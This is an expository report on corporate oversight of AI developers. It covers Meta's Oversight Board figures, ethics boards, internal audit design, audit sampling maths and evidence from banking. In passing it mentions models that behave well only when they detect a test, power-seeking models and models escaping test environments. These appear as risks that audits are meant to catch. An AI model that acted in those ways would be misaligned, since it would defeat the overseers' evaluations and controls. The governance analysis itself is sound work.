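Meta must respond to its Oversight Board's recommendations, which has produced the best data on what happens to an ethics board's advice. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) states that Meta had implemented, was implementing or was already following 74% of the 317 recommendations made since 2021. The detailed counts are much less favorable.

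| Status on 18 August 2025 | Number | Share of 317 |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta reports that it has done this or already did it, but has published no proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined, in some cases after a feasibility study | 46 | 15% |
| Meta left out the recommendation or reframed it | 26 | 8% |

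The first four rows add up to 77%, which does not quite match the headline. The rows also total 315 recommendations, perhaps because two were still awaiting an answer. More importantly, only 19% of the recommendations have public proof of full implementation, or 34% if partial implementation counts.

The Oversight Board produced these numbers itself. According to its *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*, a committee of its members judges Meta's progress from public and internal company data. A high figure benefits both organizations by making Meta look responsive and the Oversight Board look influential. The 19% figure is more credible than the 74% figure because it requires published evidence and makes neither organization look especially good.

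By Meta's own count, it had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). An appendix to the report covers 89 of them: 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 long-term and 2 with no further updates planned. Meta's categories are also more generous. In its *Oversight Board recommendations*, "implementing in full" includes recommendations that the company has promised to carry out but hasn't yet.

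Some disagreements between an ethics board and a company arise because the board's advice is unclear. The Oversight Board asked Meta for information about its enforcement in general during the COVID-19 pandemic, but Meta replied about its efforts against COVID-19 misinformation. The two sides had communicated only in writing, and the recommendation did not define what would count as success. An ethics board can avoid many such misunderstandings by specifying what the company should publish or change, and by when.

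Fully implementing a board's advice doesn't show that the advice did any good. Meta had been removing many posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", to refer to people it had designated as dangerous. After Meta followed its Oversight Board's advice to relax the rule, the daily number of posts that contained the word and drew more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5% between March–August 2024 and October 2024–April 2025. That suggests the change affected what people could post, but events in the Middle East could also have changed how often people used the word.

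All these percentages give a small change to a notice the same weight as a change to the whole system. On 7 January 2025 Meta announced its largest policy change in years, which loosened its rules on hateful speech and replaced professional fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, user comments that add context to posts. The Oversight Board could not reverse the policy, but it criticised the announcement as hasty and a departure from normal procedure. That April it issued 17 recommendations, including that Meta study the effects on human rights and report its progress every six months.

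A board may also remain formally independent while its standards move towards those of the company it judges. Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025) examined the Oversight Board's first six decisions after Meta changed its rules and argued that the Board was becoming more tolerant of harmful or discriminatory speech. The Board maintained that the new rules had not affected the outcomes. Six decisions are too few to settle the question, especially since the members split on several of them.

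The pattern continued in 2026. In September Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board (2026) acknowledged that Meta was testing carefully before expanding the system, as the board had advised. But Meta had not yet sent a report the board had requested on how the company would weigh the risks in each country. The board also urged Meta not to treat the notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking. Meta hoped the notes would end the need for its fact-checking programme in the region, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*.

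In October, Meta's Oversight Board complained of "recurrent enforcement failures" around the elections in the United States and Brazil, as The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026) reports. After Brazil's 2022 election, the board had asked Meta to publish measures of how well its election safeguards worked. Meta had still not done so four years after that election, according to Exame's *Comitê da Meta diz estar preocupado com 'falhas recorrentes'* (2026).

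Meta seems willing to accept advice on individual posts, labels and notices, but much less willing to let advice determine the company's direction. Releasing a frontier model is closer to a decision about direction, so the Oversight Board's 34% figure probably overstates how often a developer would follow similar advice on a major launch.

### Resources

An ethics board that needs the company to approve its budget each year has an incentive to soften its criticism. Meta reduces this problem by funding its Oversight Board in advance through a trust. In 2024 Meta added $30 million, enough to fund the board through 2027, although the board also made budget cuts. As that date approaches, the board's members will again need money from the company they are judging. A rolling commitment, under which the company always keeps three years' funding in the trust, would prevent this, but the company would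 have to keep paying for the board even if it decided the board was useless.

Pay also affects how freely members can resign. Axon paid its members $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting and travel expenses. With two regular meetings a year, members earned $15,000, which most senior professionals could afford to lose. Members of the Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure sums for part-time work. A board that had to examine the evidence on each new model would need to meet far more than twice a year. Higher pay buys more of an expert's time, but it makes resigning in protest more expensive.

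Outside members also depend on people inside the company to tell them what is happening, and those people may be in a weak position. Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. Many found that their company's published principles had little connection with its daily work. The interviews revealed three main obstacles:

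- Teams organised their work around product launches, so an ethical concern looked like a delay.
- Managers rewarded results they could measure, and ethical improvements were hard to measure.
- Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on to learn about projects and persuade colleagues.

The staff had responsibility for ethics but little authority over products, so they had to rely on persuasion. Raising a problem could put their position and reputation at risk, and the risk was greater for workers from marginalised groups. This was a small qualitative study, so it cannot show how common these problems are, and people with frustrating jobs may have been more willing to talk. But the findings fit what happened to one team at Microsoft.

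That team, called ethics and society, had about 30 employees in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, Microsoft cut it to about seven people in a reorganisation and later laid off the rest. The team had recently been working on the risks of putting OpenAI's technology into Microsoft's products. Microsoft kept Aether and the Office of Responsible AI to set policy and review cases, but it had fewer people working alongside designers, where they might notice problems before anyone referred them for review.

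An ethics board can protect its access to information by letting employees contact it confidentially, without going through a manager. It will hear some personal grievances and mistaken concerns, so it needs a few staff of its own to investigate. Axon's board got this kind of help from the Policing Project, which did research and drafted the board's reports.

### The charge of ethics washing

Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company advertises ethical commitments without changing what it does. Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher then working at Google, used the term when the company dropped its advisory council. An ethics board is well suited to ethics washing because the company gets good publicity when it announces the members, before they have given any advice. Politicians may also conclude that the company is dealing with the problem and that a law is unnecessary. Critics of the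 Oversight Board complain that it avoids controversial decisions and measures its success badly.

The usual argument for an ethics board without a veto is that it can still inform people, slow the company down and create a public record. The former members of Axon's board made this argument in their resignation statement. They had seen what the company was thinking of building, and could warn the public and legislators while there was still time to act. Axon announced the school drones itself, but if the members had not spoken publicly, people would not have known about the 8–4 vote, the safeguards the members had considered or the mixed evidence on whether Tasers reduce the use of force.

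This reply is convincing for a board that can publish its views, but weaker for one that advises in private, because outsiders have to take the company's word for any effect. Aether may have been more influential than Axon's board, since refusing sales costs a company more than leaving a feature out of a camera, but nobody outside Microsoft can check.

The harm from ethics washing also depends on what would have happened without the board. If legislators would otherwise have passed a good law, even a moderately useful advisory board could leave the public worse off. If they would have done nothing, even a weak board is an improvement. It is hard to show that any of these four boards delayed a law, and members of Axon's board said one aim of their work was to help legislators regulate the industry.

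An ethics board can have real influence at some times and little at others. Axon's board influenced products for years, but the company then ignored it on the most important question the board had faced.

### How an outsider can judge a board

Famous members, regular meetings and a long list of accepted recommendations are poor signs of influence, because a company can have all of them without changing an important decision. Several other things are more informative, and an outsider can look for most of them in public documents:

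- **What the company must bring to the board, and when.** A useful mandate names specific decisions and requires consultation before the company announces them. An outsider can then compare the board's cases with the company's largest launches and contracts. If the major ones are missing, the board is working on side issues.
- **Who controls publication.** Members should be able to publish an objection without the company's permission, after at most a short delay to fix any security weakness.
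- **Whether the company publishes its refusals.** Meta's 46 refusals are a better sign than a perfect record would be, because a board whose advice always gets accepted may be asking only for what the company already wants. The reasons for each refusal matter too, since a company that has to explain itself gives critics something to test.
- **Who can end the board or stop its funding.** If one executive can do either at short notice, members will know it when they write their advice. Money already in a trust and fixed terms of office give them more freedom.
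- **What the board has cost the company.** An outsider can look for a named product, customer or launch that the company gave up after the board objected. Axon's decision on face recognition comes close, though the main account is the members' own.
- **What former members say.** People who have left can often speak more freely than those still serving, unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Whether such agreements exist is worth asking before anyone treats the members' silence as approval.

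## Setting up an internal audit function for AI risk

Internal auditors can examine a company's records directly, whereas an AI ethics board mostly sees what the company chooses to show it. The auditors report to the board of directors rather than to the managers whose work they check. Their questions are also narrower than an ethics board's. If a company requires a safety evaluation before its staff may use a new model, for example, the auditors would check whether the evaluation took place every time, whether it covered the model that staff actually used, and whether anyone could bypass it. They would not normally redo the evaluation.

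What they test, in other words, is the company's controls. A control is anything a company does to manage a risk, from a locked server room to a rule that two people must sign. Other checks on an AI developer can look similar, but they answer different questions:

| Check | What it asks | Who usually does it | Who hears the result first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | What can this model do, and how does it behave? | Research or safety staff, sometimes outside testers | Managers deciding on training or release |
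| Red-teaming | Can an attacker make the model or its safeguards fail? | Staff or hired experts who play the attacker | The team that owns the model |
| Compliance | Is the company following the law and its own policies? | Second-line staff | Management |
| External audit | Does the company meet a set standard, such as an accounting rule? | An independent firm | Directors, and often stockholders or regulators |
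| Internal audit | Do the company's controls work, including the evaluations, red-teaming and compliance checks? | A team independent of management | The board |

The chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, while the head of internal audit tells it how far it can trust that estimate. For example, the head of internal audit might report that the method behind the estimate is flawed.

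Internal auditors cannot stop a launch. If the head of internal audit concludes that managers have accepted more risk than the company says it will tolerate, they must raise this with senior management and, if that fails, with the board, which is responsible for resolving the problem. Internal audit therefore does little for a company whose directors are unwilling to act on its findings.

### What keeps the auditors independent

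The profession's rules are the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which took effect on 9 January 2025, according to Grant Thornton's *New Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). They are professional standards, so a company with no other obligation can ignore them. Their main protections are:

- The board authorises the appointment and removal of the head of internal audit. Senior management only gives its views.
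- The head reports directly to the board, and meets it without senior management present at least once a year, preferably every quarter. For everyday administration the head often reports to the chief executive.
- The auditors have unrestricted access to the data, records, people and property they need. If managers restrict it and will not give way, the head must tell the board.
- The board approves the audit plan and the budget, so managers cannot quietly starve the auditors of money.
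- Auditors do not review work for which they were recently responsible.

The rule on pay is weaker because the board only gives senior management "input" on the performance review and pay of the head of internal audit, which leaves management with the larger say. At an AI developer, the chief executive could influence the pay of the person who checks whether the chief executive followed the safety framework. A developer could prevent this by letting the board set the pay itself. It could also pay its auditors in cash rather than stock.

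A company with more than one board also has to decide which one its auditors report to. OpenAI could have its auditors report on safety to the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, because the commercial company's directors cannot replace that committee's members. At Anthropic, the natural choice would be the safety and risk committee. Internal auditors usually report to the audit committee, but its members tend to know more about accounting than about AI.

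### Schuett's case for the function

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023, expanded in 2024), Schuett goes further than his earlier work on the three lines model and argues that these developers need the third line, internal audit, in particular. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards can fail after release, and models can spread quickly through theft or copying. Because methods for assessing these risks are immature, some of a developer's methods are probably wrong, and someone should be responsible for identifying them.

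He gives four reasons to distrust a developer's model evaluations. The company may not test for some capabilities. Results from the laboratory may not carry over to real use. The people who test a model during training often also built it, and they want it to succeed. And most tests record only what a model does, which is misleading if it behaves differently when it detects a test. Internal auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. They could also hire outside hackers to attack the company's security, and check whether staff follow the safety framework in substance or comply with it only formally.

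The second benefit is a better-informed board. Internal audit might have given OpenAI's directors a source of information besides the chief executive in the crisis of November 2023, though Schuett does not claim it would have prevented the crisis.

Schuett's third suggestion is that internal audit could be a contact point for whistleblowers. An engineer might see signs of power-seeking behavior in a model, while the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire anyone who objects. The engineer could go to the auditors, who could tell the board without sensitive details leaving the company. Schuett concedes that this is not a typical role for internal audit. It could also create a conflict, because an auditor who has advised the engineer on self-protection might later have to judge the engineer's claim impartially.

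Schuett concedes three limits:

- **Friction.** Auditors take up the time of researchers and executives, and can delay decisions. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before its release. Schuett thinks that auditors would probably have found flaws in some of the risk assessments, and that repeating the work could have taken weeks or months more.
- **Capture.** Senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. Schuett therefore wants outside auditors, independent red teams and ethics boards as well.
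- **Dependence on individuals.** The function is only as good as its staff's ability and willingness to find bad practices, and few people know both auditing and AI.

He replies to the first objection that a delay can be in the developer's own interest, and gives the example of Alphabet, which lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is not very convincing, because auditors who test risk controls might well have missed a factual error in a demonstration. A better reply is that a few weeks' delay does little harm compared with the disasters that safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

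The case for internal audit at AI developers rests entirely on analogy with other industries, where studies associate internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud. Schuett had no AI developer with an internal audit function to study. He expected research on how well the function works to become possible once a developer set one up.

### The main design choices

Schuett left open how a developer should build the function. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) address that question in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They rated each option using their judgement, based on auditing standards and practice elsewhere, because they had no results from AI developers to compare.

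#### What to audit

| Level | Examples | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether capability tests are valid, and whether filters block harmful answers | Fast, as attackers find new methods | High: it needs scarce specialists and can hold up a release |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring, incident response, protection against theft of the model | More slowly | Medium: ordinary IT auditors have many of the skills |
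| Governance | Who decides, what reaches the board, whether anyone skipped a required approval | Slowest | Low: mostly interviews and documents |

An audit at one level can miss a failure at another. In 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written procedures that would have reassured auditors who read only those documents, but it left a known software vulnerability unpatched and hackers exploited it.

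Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the most durable because lines of authority seldom change, but this seems doubtful at frontier developers. In 2026 alone, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the trust gained a majority on the company's board, and the company listed on a stock exchange. A governance audit from January would have missed these changes.

#### Who does the work

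In-house auditors know the company and can see secret material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but it has to learn how the company works and may be reluctant to criticise a client that buys its other services. Gomez and colleagues favour a mix in which an employee heads the function, is responsible for the audit plan and brings in specialists for particular audits. The arrangement can also change as a company grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with outsiders, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

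Anthropic had both an internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review its report on the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work. METR relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions instead of inspecting the most sensitive evidence. This protects secrets, but it means the reviewer's conclusion can be no more reliable than those answers.

Under any of these arrangements, the company still needs people who understand both AI and auditing. Schuett suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. Safety researchers are the obvious internal recruits, but many of them helped build the controls they would be testing, so they would need a cooling-off period before auditing their former team's work.

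#### What the auditors may see

Giving auditors unrestricted access is harder at a company whose most valuable secret is a set of computer files. Gomez and colleagues divide the evidence into four kinds: structural (organisation charts, board minutes), procedural (instructions and system designs), operational (interviews, incident records) and technical (logs, test results, the model itself). Structural documents show what the company intends, but auditors need operational evidence to find out whether staff do it.

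One proposal is to let a few cleared auditors examine technical material in a "clean room", a computing environment that has no outside network connection, prevents file copying and logs everything they do. The company can also limit how long they have access and how many queries they can run. OpenAI gave the evaluation group Apollo Research this kind of access to the hidden reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini. If the company refuses even this access, the auditors should state that they can offer only limited assurance and explain why.

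Many useful audits require little access to the model itself. For example, an auditor can compare the cryptographic fingerprints of two files, without opening either, to show that staff used the same model that testers evaluated.

#### How often to audit

Internal auditors must reassess the company's risks at least once a year, and they commonly review high-risk areas annually and low-risk ones every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three would come out between yearly audits. Auditing everything more often would exhaust the safety staff who have to answer the auditors' questions. It would be less of a burden to revise the audit plan every quarter and move auditors to the areas that have become more dangerous.

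When something unexpected happens, auditors can do a rapid review in six to eight weeks. That is too slow for an emergency. OpenAI's responders, for example, had only about two weeks' warning of the attack on Hugging Face. Monitoring systems and people with the power to stop a run have to handle emergencies, and auditors can check beforehand that the alarms reach those people.

Software can also test some controls continuously. This works well for simple checks, such as whether every use of a model has a matching approval, but someone then has to audit the software.

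#### Working with outside assessors

A board can receive reports from evaluators, security certifiers and the company's compliance staff and still overlook a risk that none of them checked. Schuett warns that a board might believe the safety framework works without knowing that the company never put parts of it into practice. To avoid such gaps, the Institute of Internal Auditors requires the head of internal audit to coordinate with other assessors. A list of which risks each assessor has checked, and when, would expose most gaps.

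Schuett also recommends that assessors use the same terms and combine their reports where appropriate. A combined report saves directors' time, but it can obscure a disagreement they need to know about. If METR and the company's own auditors disagree about a safeguard, the directors should see both opinions.

### One audit from plan to follow-up

Suppose a developer requires an authorised person to approve each new model version before anyone inside the company uses it. The approval must be based on a completed safety evaluation of that version. The company made 2,000 such decisions in the past six months, and the board wants to know whether staff follow the rule.

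The head of internal audit includes AI risk in the audit plan, which the board approves. Gomez and colleagues give a hypothetical risk register in which internal misuse of an unreleased model scores 8 and theft of a model scores 15. After the incidents of 2026, an auditor would probably score internal use higher.

**Agreeing the criteria.** The auditors settle what counts as a breach before they look at any cases. A late approval is a breach, and so is an approval for a different version. A missing record should count as one too, because otherwise a team could pass the audit by losing its records.

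The audit is most likely to fail at finding all the decisions it should cover. If the auditors choose cases from the register of approvals, they will see only those where someone asked for approval, and will miss cases like Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India. They should start from the computer logs that show when each model first ran, and then look for the matching approvals.

With good logs, software can check all 2,000 decisions for a dated approval. But a person has to read each file to judge whether the evaluation was complete and the approver had the authority, and doing that 2,000 times would take too long. The auditors therefore use attribute sampling, in which they pick decisions at random, mark each as a pass or a breach, and count the breaches.

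Suppose that 5% of all decisions are breaches. Each random pick then has a 95% chance of being clean, and the chance that 59 picks are all clean is

$$0.95^{59}\approx 0.0485.$$

If the rate were higher, a clean sample would be rarer still. So if 59 decisions show no breach, the auditors can report with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below 5%. With 58 decisions the chance would be 5.1%, just too high. If the auditors want to allow one breach, they need 93 decisions, because the chance of finding at most one would then be

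$$0.95^{93}+93\times 0.05\times 0.95^{92}\approx 0.04998.$$

The larger sample costs more work, but it is fairer to a company that makes few mistakes:

| True breach rate | Chance of passing: 59 decisions, no breach | Chance of passing: 93 decisions, at most one breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 55% | 76% |
| 2% | 30% | 44% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 5.0% |

A company with a breach rate of 1% would fail the smaller test almost half the time. Failing means the auditors cannot rule out a rate of 5%, but it does not prove the rate is that high.

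The auditors must also fix the sample size in advance. If they test 59 decisions, find one breach, and then extend the sample to 93 to use the rule that allows one breach, they give the company a second chance to pass. A company with a 5% breach rate would pass this two-stage test about 7.5% of the time, so the auditors could claim only 92.5% confidence.

**Testing and reporting.** Suppose the auditors checked a sample of 93 decisions and found two breaches. One team had started work a day before its approval arrived, and another had used a new version of a model under an approval for the old one. The test has failed, and the auditors can say with 95% confidence only that the breach rate is below about 6.6%. They then look for the cause. Perhaps the software that starts a model checks whether the project has an approval, but not whether the approval covers that version.

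The audit report should give the finding, its likely consequences, a recommendation, management's response, and who will fix the problem and by when. Here the auditors might recommend that the software refuse to start any file whose fingerprint does not match an approved one. If managers disagree with the finding, the Institute of Internal Auditors expects the two sides to discuss it, but the auditors need not change their results without a valid reason.

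The auditors follow up once managers report that they have fixed the software. They try to start an unapproved version themselves and draw a new random sample from decisions made after the change. If the company has missed its deadline, the board should hear that too, since the delay may mean that managers have decided to accept the risk.

#### What a clean sample leaves open

A breach rate below 5% could still mean nearly 100 breaches in 2,000 decisions. To show that the rate is below 1%, the auditors would need a sample of 299 decisions with no breaches, and the whole set could still contain 19. Random sampling is also no more likely to pick a serious breach than a minor one. If one of the 2,000 decisions let staff run a dangerous model without approval, a random sample of 59 would have a 3% chance of including it. The auditors should therefore examine every decision about the most capable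 models and every emergency bypass, and sample the rest at random.

**Even a perfect score would not show that the approval steps are adequate.** Staff might complete every evaluation properly while the model recognises the test and behaves well during it. An approval before first use also does little to stop a model from escaping its test environment weeks later. Auditors distinguish between whether a control operates and whether its design could work, and attribute sampling tests only the first, however large the sample. To judge the design, they can examine whether following the steps exactly would have prevented past incidents. That takes technical knowledge and judgement.

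### The older meaning of an internal AI audit

An earlier approach looked more directly at whether a system might do harm. Raji, Smart and colleagues, many of them at Google, set it out in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). In their process, a company's own staff examine an AI system from its conception to its launch:

1. Scoping: they ask what the system is for and whom it could harm.
2. Mapping: they identify who is building it and who has a stake in it.
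3. Collecting documents: they gather records of how the team built the model and where its data came from.
4. Testing: they try to make the system fail, and rank the failures by how likely and how serious they are.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's ethical principles and draw up a plan to reduce the risks, or conclude that the product should not launch.

Schuett treats this as a different sense of the term, in which an audit is "internal" only because employees carry it out. The auditors in the 2020 process need not report to the board, and they examine a product rather than the company's risk management. They are better placed to notice that a product is a bad idea, but they are also easier to overrule. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, both left Google soon afterwards.

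The testing and documentation in the 2020 process have since become common, and frontier developers publish long reports on their models' capabilities and safeguards. Later work has moved towards the organisation around the model, first with Schuett's two papers and then with the proposals by Gomez and colleagues. Gomez and colleagues wrote partly in response to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code are expected to assign responsibility for giving the board or a similar body assurance about their risk management, though they can do this without an internal audit team. Product reviews and internal audit fit together well, because a review like the 2020 process is a control, and internal auditors can test whether the company carries it out and acts on the results.

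### What developers disclose and what exchanges require

In the 2024 version of his paper, Schuett wrote that no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function. He relied on public information and acknowledged that companies might have one under another name. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that any assurance at these companies covered their governance or their compliance with their safety frameworks. Most of the assurance they found consisted of outside testing of particular models, along with security certificates.

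Among the largest companies, by contrast, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have had internal audit departments for years, overseen by their boards' audit committees. These departments do not necessarily improve AI safety, and it is unclear from the outside how much time, if any, they spend on frontier models.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI now has internal auditors who cover AI safety. The main roles in their published procedures for releasing models go to executives, advisers and directors. This is only weak evidence that they lack such auditors, because auditors would review release decisions afterwards and should have no part in making them. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team comes closest to the spirit of internal audit, as it has an explicit mandate to show how the company's methods for controlling its models could fail. But it studies models and techniques, and it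 would need to report directly to the board before it counted as a third line.

An AI developer that goes public may have to set up an internal audit function, depending on which stock exchange it chooses. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have one that assesses their risk management and internal controls, and gives newly listed companies a year to set it up. They may outsource the function, but not to the firm that audits their accounts. Nasdaq proposed an equivalent rule in 2013 but withdrew it, and still has none. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq, so its exchange does not require it to have internal auditors. OpenAI has not yet listed, so whether it faces the requirement will depend on the exchange it chooses.

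Even the New York rule would not require internal auditors to examine AI. A company could comply with a team that audits only invoices and payroll, and a newly listed company has a strong reason to focus on finances because it must soon assess its financial controls every year. A developer that wanted credit for auditing its safety controls could publish how many days its auditors spent on them, which committee received the reports, and how many serious findings were overdue. This information would not help an attacker. Without it, outsiders would learn very little about how the company handles dangerous models from an announcement that it has an internal audit function.

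## Checking the design against evidence from banking and other industries

A complete record of what a developer's auditors did would not show whether they had prevented any harm. There are also too few frontier developers to find out by comparing those that have such governance tools with those that don't. Suppose there were ten developers, and five had a strong board safety committee. Suppose each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year was 1% without a committee and 0.5% with one. After ten years, there would be a 47% chance that no developer had caused a catastrophe. If there had been exactly one catastrophe, there would be a one-in-three chance that a developer with a committee had caused it.

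Near misses are more common than accidents, but few become public, and a company that monitors its models well will record more of them than one that doesn't. Banks and other large companies publish accounts every year and have routine losses that can be counted.

### How careful companies distort the comparison

Careful companies may both build strong controls and take fewer risks, which makes the controls look more effective than they are. Imagine 100 companies, half of them careful and half bold. A careful company has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year, and a bold one has a 10% chance. Strong controls make no difference to either, but 40 of the careful companies have them and only 10 of the bold ones do. The accident rates with and without strong controls are then

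$$\frac{40\times 2\%+10\times 10\%}{50}=3.6\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{10\times 2\%+40\times 10\%}{50}=8.4\%.$$

A researcher would find 57% fewer accidents at companies with strong controls, even though the controls did nothing. The studies of foundation-owned companies have the same weakness. The error can also make controls look useless or even harmful, as when a bank hires stronger risk staff because it plans to trade in risky products.

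Three studies handle this problem differently. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) examined whether US banks with stronger risk management had smaller extreme losses. *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2013) related the quality of a company's internal auditors to wrongdoing by its senior managers. *Are Internal Audits Associated with Reductions in Perceived Risk?* (Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues, 2020), the German survey mentioned earlier, compared business units within the same companies.

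| Comparison | Sample | Measure of harm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks with stronger and weaker risk management | 72 listed US bank holding companies, 1995–2010 | Average fall in the bank's stock on its worst 5% of trading days | Falls 5.4% to 13.2% smaller per standard deviation of strength |
| Companies with better and worse internal audit | 617 companies, 2000–2009 | Credible allegations of fraud, bribery or other deliberate misconduct | Misconduct about 24% to 30% less likely per standard deviation of quality |
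| Audited units and similar unaudited ones | Multinational companies in Germany | Unit managers' own ratings of risk | A greater perceived decline in risk at audited units |

One standard deviation is roughly the gap between a middling company and one that is stronger than five out of six others.

### Risk staff and risk committees at banks

Ellul and Yerramilli built an index from six facts about each bank. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether any independent member had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

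The average bank's stock fell by 4.7% on its worst days. For a bank that scored one standard deviation higher on the index, the estimated fall would be about 4.4% based on comparisons between banks, or 4.1% based on changes within each bank over time. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it, and their stock losses on their worst days were about 11% smaller.

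The researchers first looked for signs that a bank's character determines both its controls and its risks. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade than other banks, and did not strengthen it any faster. This is consistent with bold companies staying bold, so the selection problem applies here.

Comparing each bank with itself over time rules out explanations based on traits that never change, and the link between controls and risk still held. But a bank's appetite for risk can change too. A new chief executive might promote the risk officer and sell the riskiest assets in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000, reasoning that those banks' choices could not directly affect this bank's later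 losses. The link held again, but banks of similar size may share markets, regulators and hopes of a government rescue, so the method does not fully isolate the effect of the controls. Ellul and Yerramilli think that both explanations are partly right and very hard to separate.

The results for board risk committees alone are mixed. Banks whose committees had scored well before the crisis had fewer bad loans and milder falls in 2007 and 2008. But over the whole period, the researchers found no significant link between the committee's score and the size of a bank's worst falls. They used the risk officer's relative pay as a measure of the officer's power, and found a significant link between pay and those falls only when they compared different banks. These null results could mean that a committee or a well-paid officer achieves little alone, or that meeting often and having one former banker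 are poor measures of how well a committee works.

By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, up from 40% in 1994, yet the industry still went through a severe crisis. Having a chief risk officer no longer distinguished careful banks from careless ones. The officer's rank and pay varied much more. On average over the whole period, the officer was among the five best-paid executives at only about a fifth of the banks.

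### Internal audit and misconduct

Ege gave each company a score from zero to six. A company earned one point each if its auditors had more experience, more professional certificates and more training than the median. It earned another point each if internal audit had an above-average budget for its industry, reported to the board's audit committee, and did not serve as a training ground for managers. For a company that was average in other respects, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a yearly chance of misconduct of 1.1% instead of 1.6%.

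The auditors' competence accounted for this result. Ege found no significant link between misconduct and what he called objectivity, which mainly reflects whether auditors report to the audit committee and how well the company funds them. This is weak evidence that a developer can safely put its auditors under the chief executive, because about 87% of the observations came from companies whose auditors already reported to the audit committee, which left few others for comparison.

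A formal reporting line can also be misleading. Ege quotes an audit committee member who said that the head of internal audit "technically" reported to the committee's chair but "in reality" to the chief executive. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues, 2016) treats independence and competence as jointly important, but Ege found no extra effect from combining competence and objectivity.

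Ege tried to rule out other explanations by adjusting for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the outside auditor. He also compared companies caught in misconduct with similar companies that were not. The offenders had less competent internal auditors at the time and hired more experienced and better certified ones afterwards. The later hiring shows that companies in trouble see better internal auditors as part of the remedy, or think that regulators do, but it does not show that the remedy works.

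His data also cover only misconduct that led to enforcement action or a settled lawsuit. If a good auditor finds a fraud early, the company may fix it before outsiders notice. The recorded rate would then fall even if managers misbehaved as often as before. Stopping fraud early is still useful even if it doesn't deter managers from committing it.

The evidence was weaker for misconduct unrelated to accounting, which is closer to what an AI safety auditor would look for. The overall score was still significantly linked to such misconduct, but competence alone was not. Auditors who are good at finding false invoices may be less good at finding other kinds of wrongdoing, and even less good at finding dangers that involve no wrongdoing.

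Carcello and colleagues handle the selection problem best because they compare audited and unaudited units of the same company, which share its culture. But auditors tend to choose units that look risky, and a unit at its worst often improves without an audit. Matching it with a similar unit reduces this problem but may not remove it. Managers who have just spent weeks answering auditors' questions may also want to believe that the audit helped.

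More recent work looks beyond fraud and accounting. *The Real Effects of Internal Audit Function Quality* (Abbott, Barr-Pulliam and colleagues, 2022) found that companies with better internal audit invested more efficiently, though not in every subgroup tested. The link was stronger at complex companies and at those with more investment opportunities. Frontier developers fit both descriptions, but the study measured only whether companies invested too much or too little and did not assess the safety of their investments.

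### Using internal audit to train managers

Some companies give promising employees a few years in internal audit and then promote them into management. This was the case in about a third of Ege's observations. The practice attracts ambitious people and teaches future managers how controls work. It also gives an auditor a reason to go easy on a manager who might soon be their boss. Ege cites research by Messier and colleagues in which external auditors regarded such internal auditors as less objective.

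Contrary to this worry, Carcello and colleagues found that companies that used internal audit as a training ground reported larger reductions in risk. This may be because rotating staff are more talented or know the business better. But managers may also give kinder ratings to audits by future colleagues, so a study based on managers' perceptions cannot settle whether these auditors are too lenient. Ege found more misconduct at companies that used internal audit this way, but the link was not significant once he adjusted for other differences.

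An AI developer might want to rotate staff through internal audit, for example by having a safety researcher spend two years there before returning to research. The researcher should not audit their old team during the cooling-off period, or any team they hope to join. The head of internal audit should not expect to move into a management job.

### Wells Fargo

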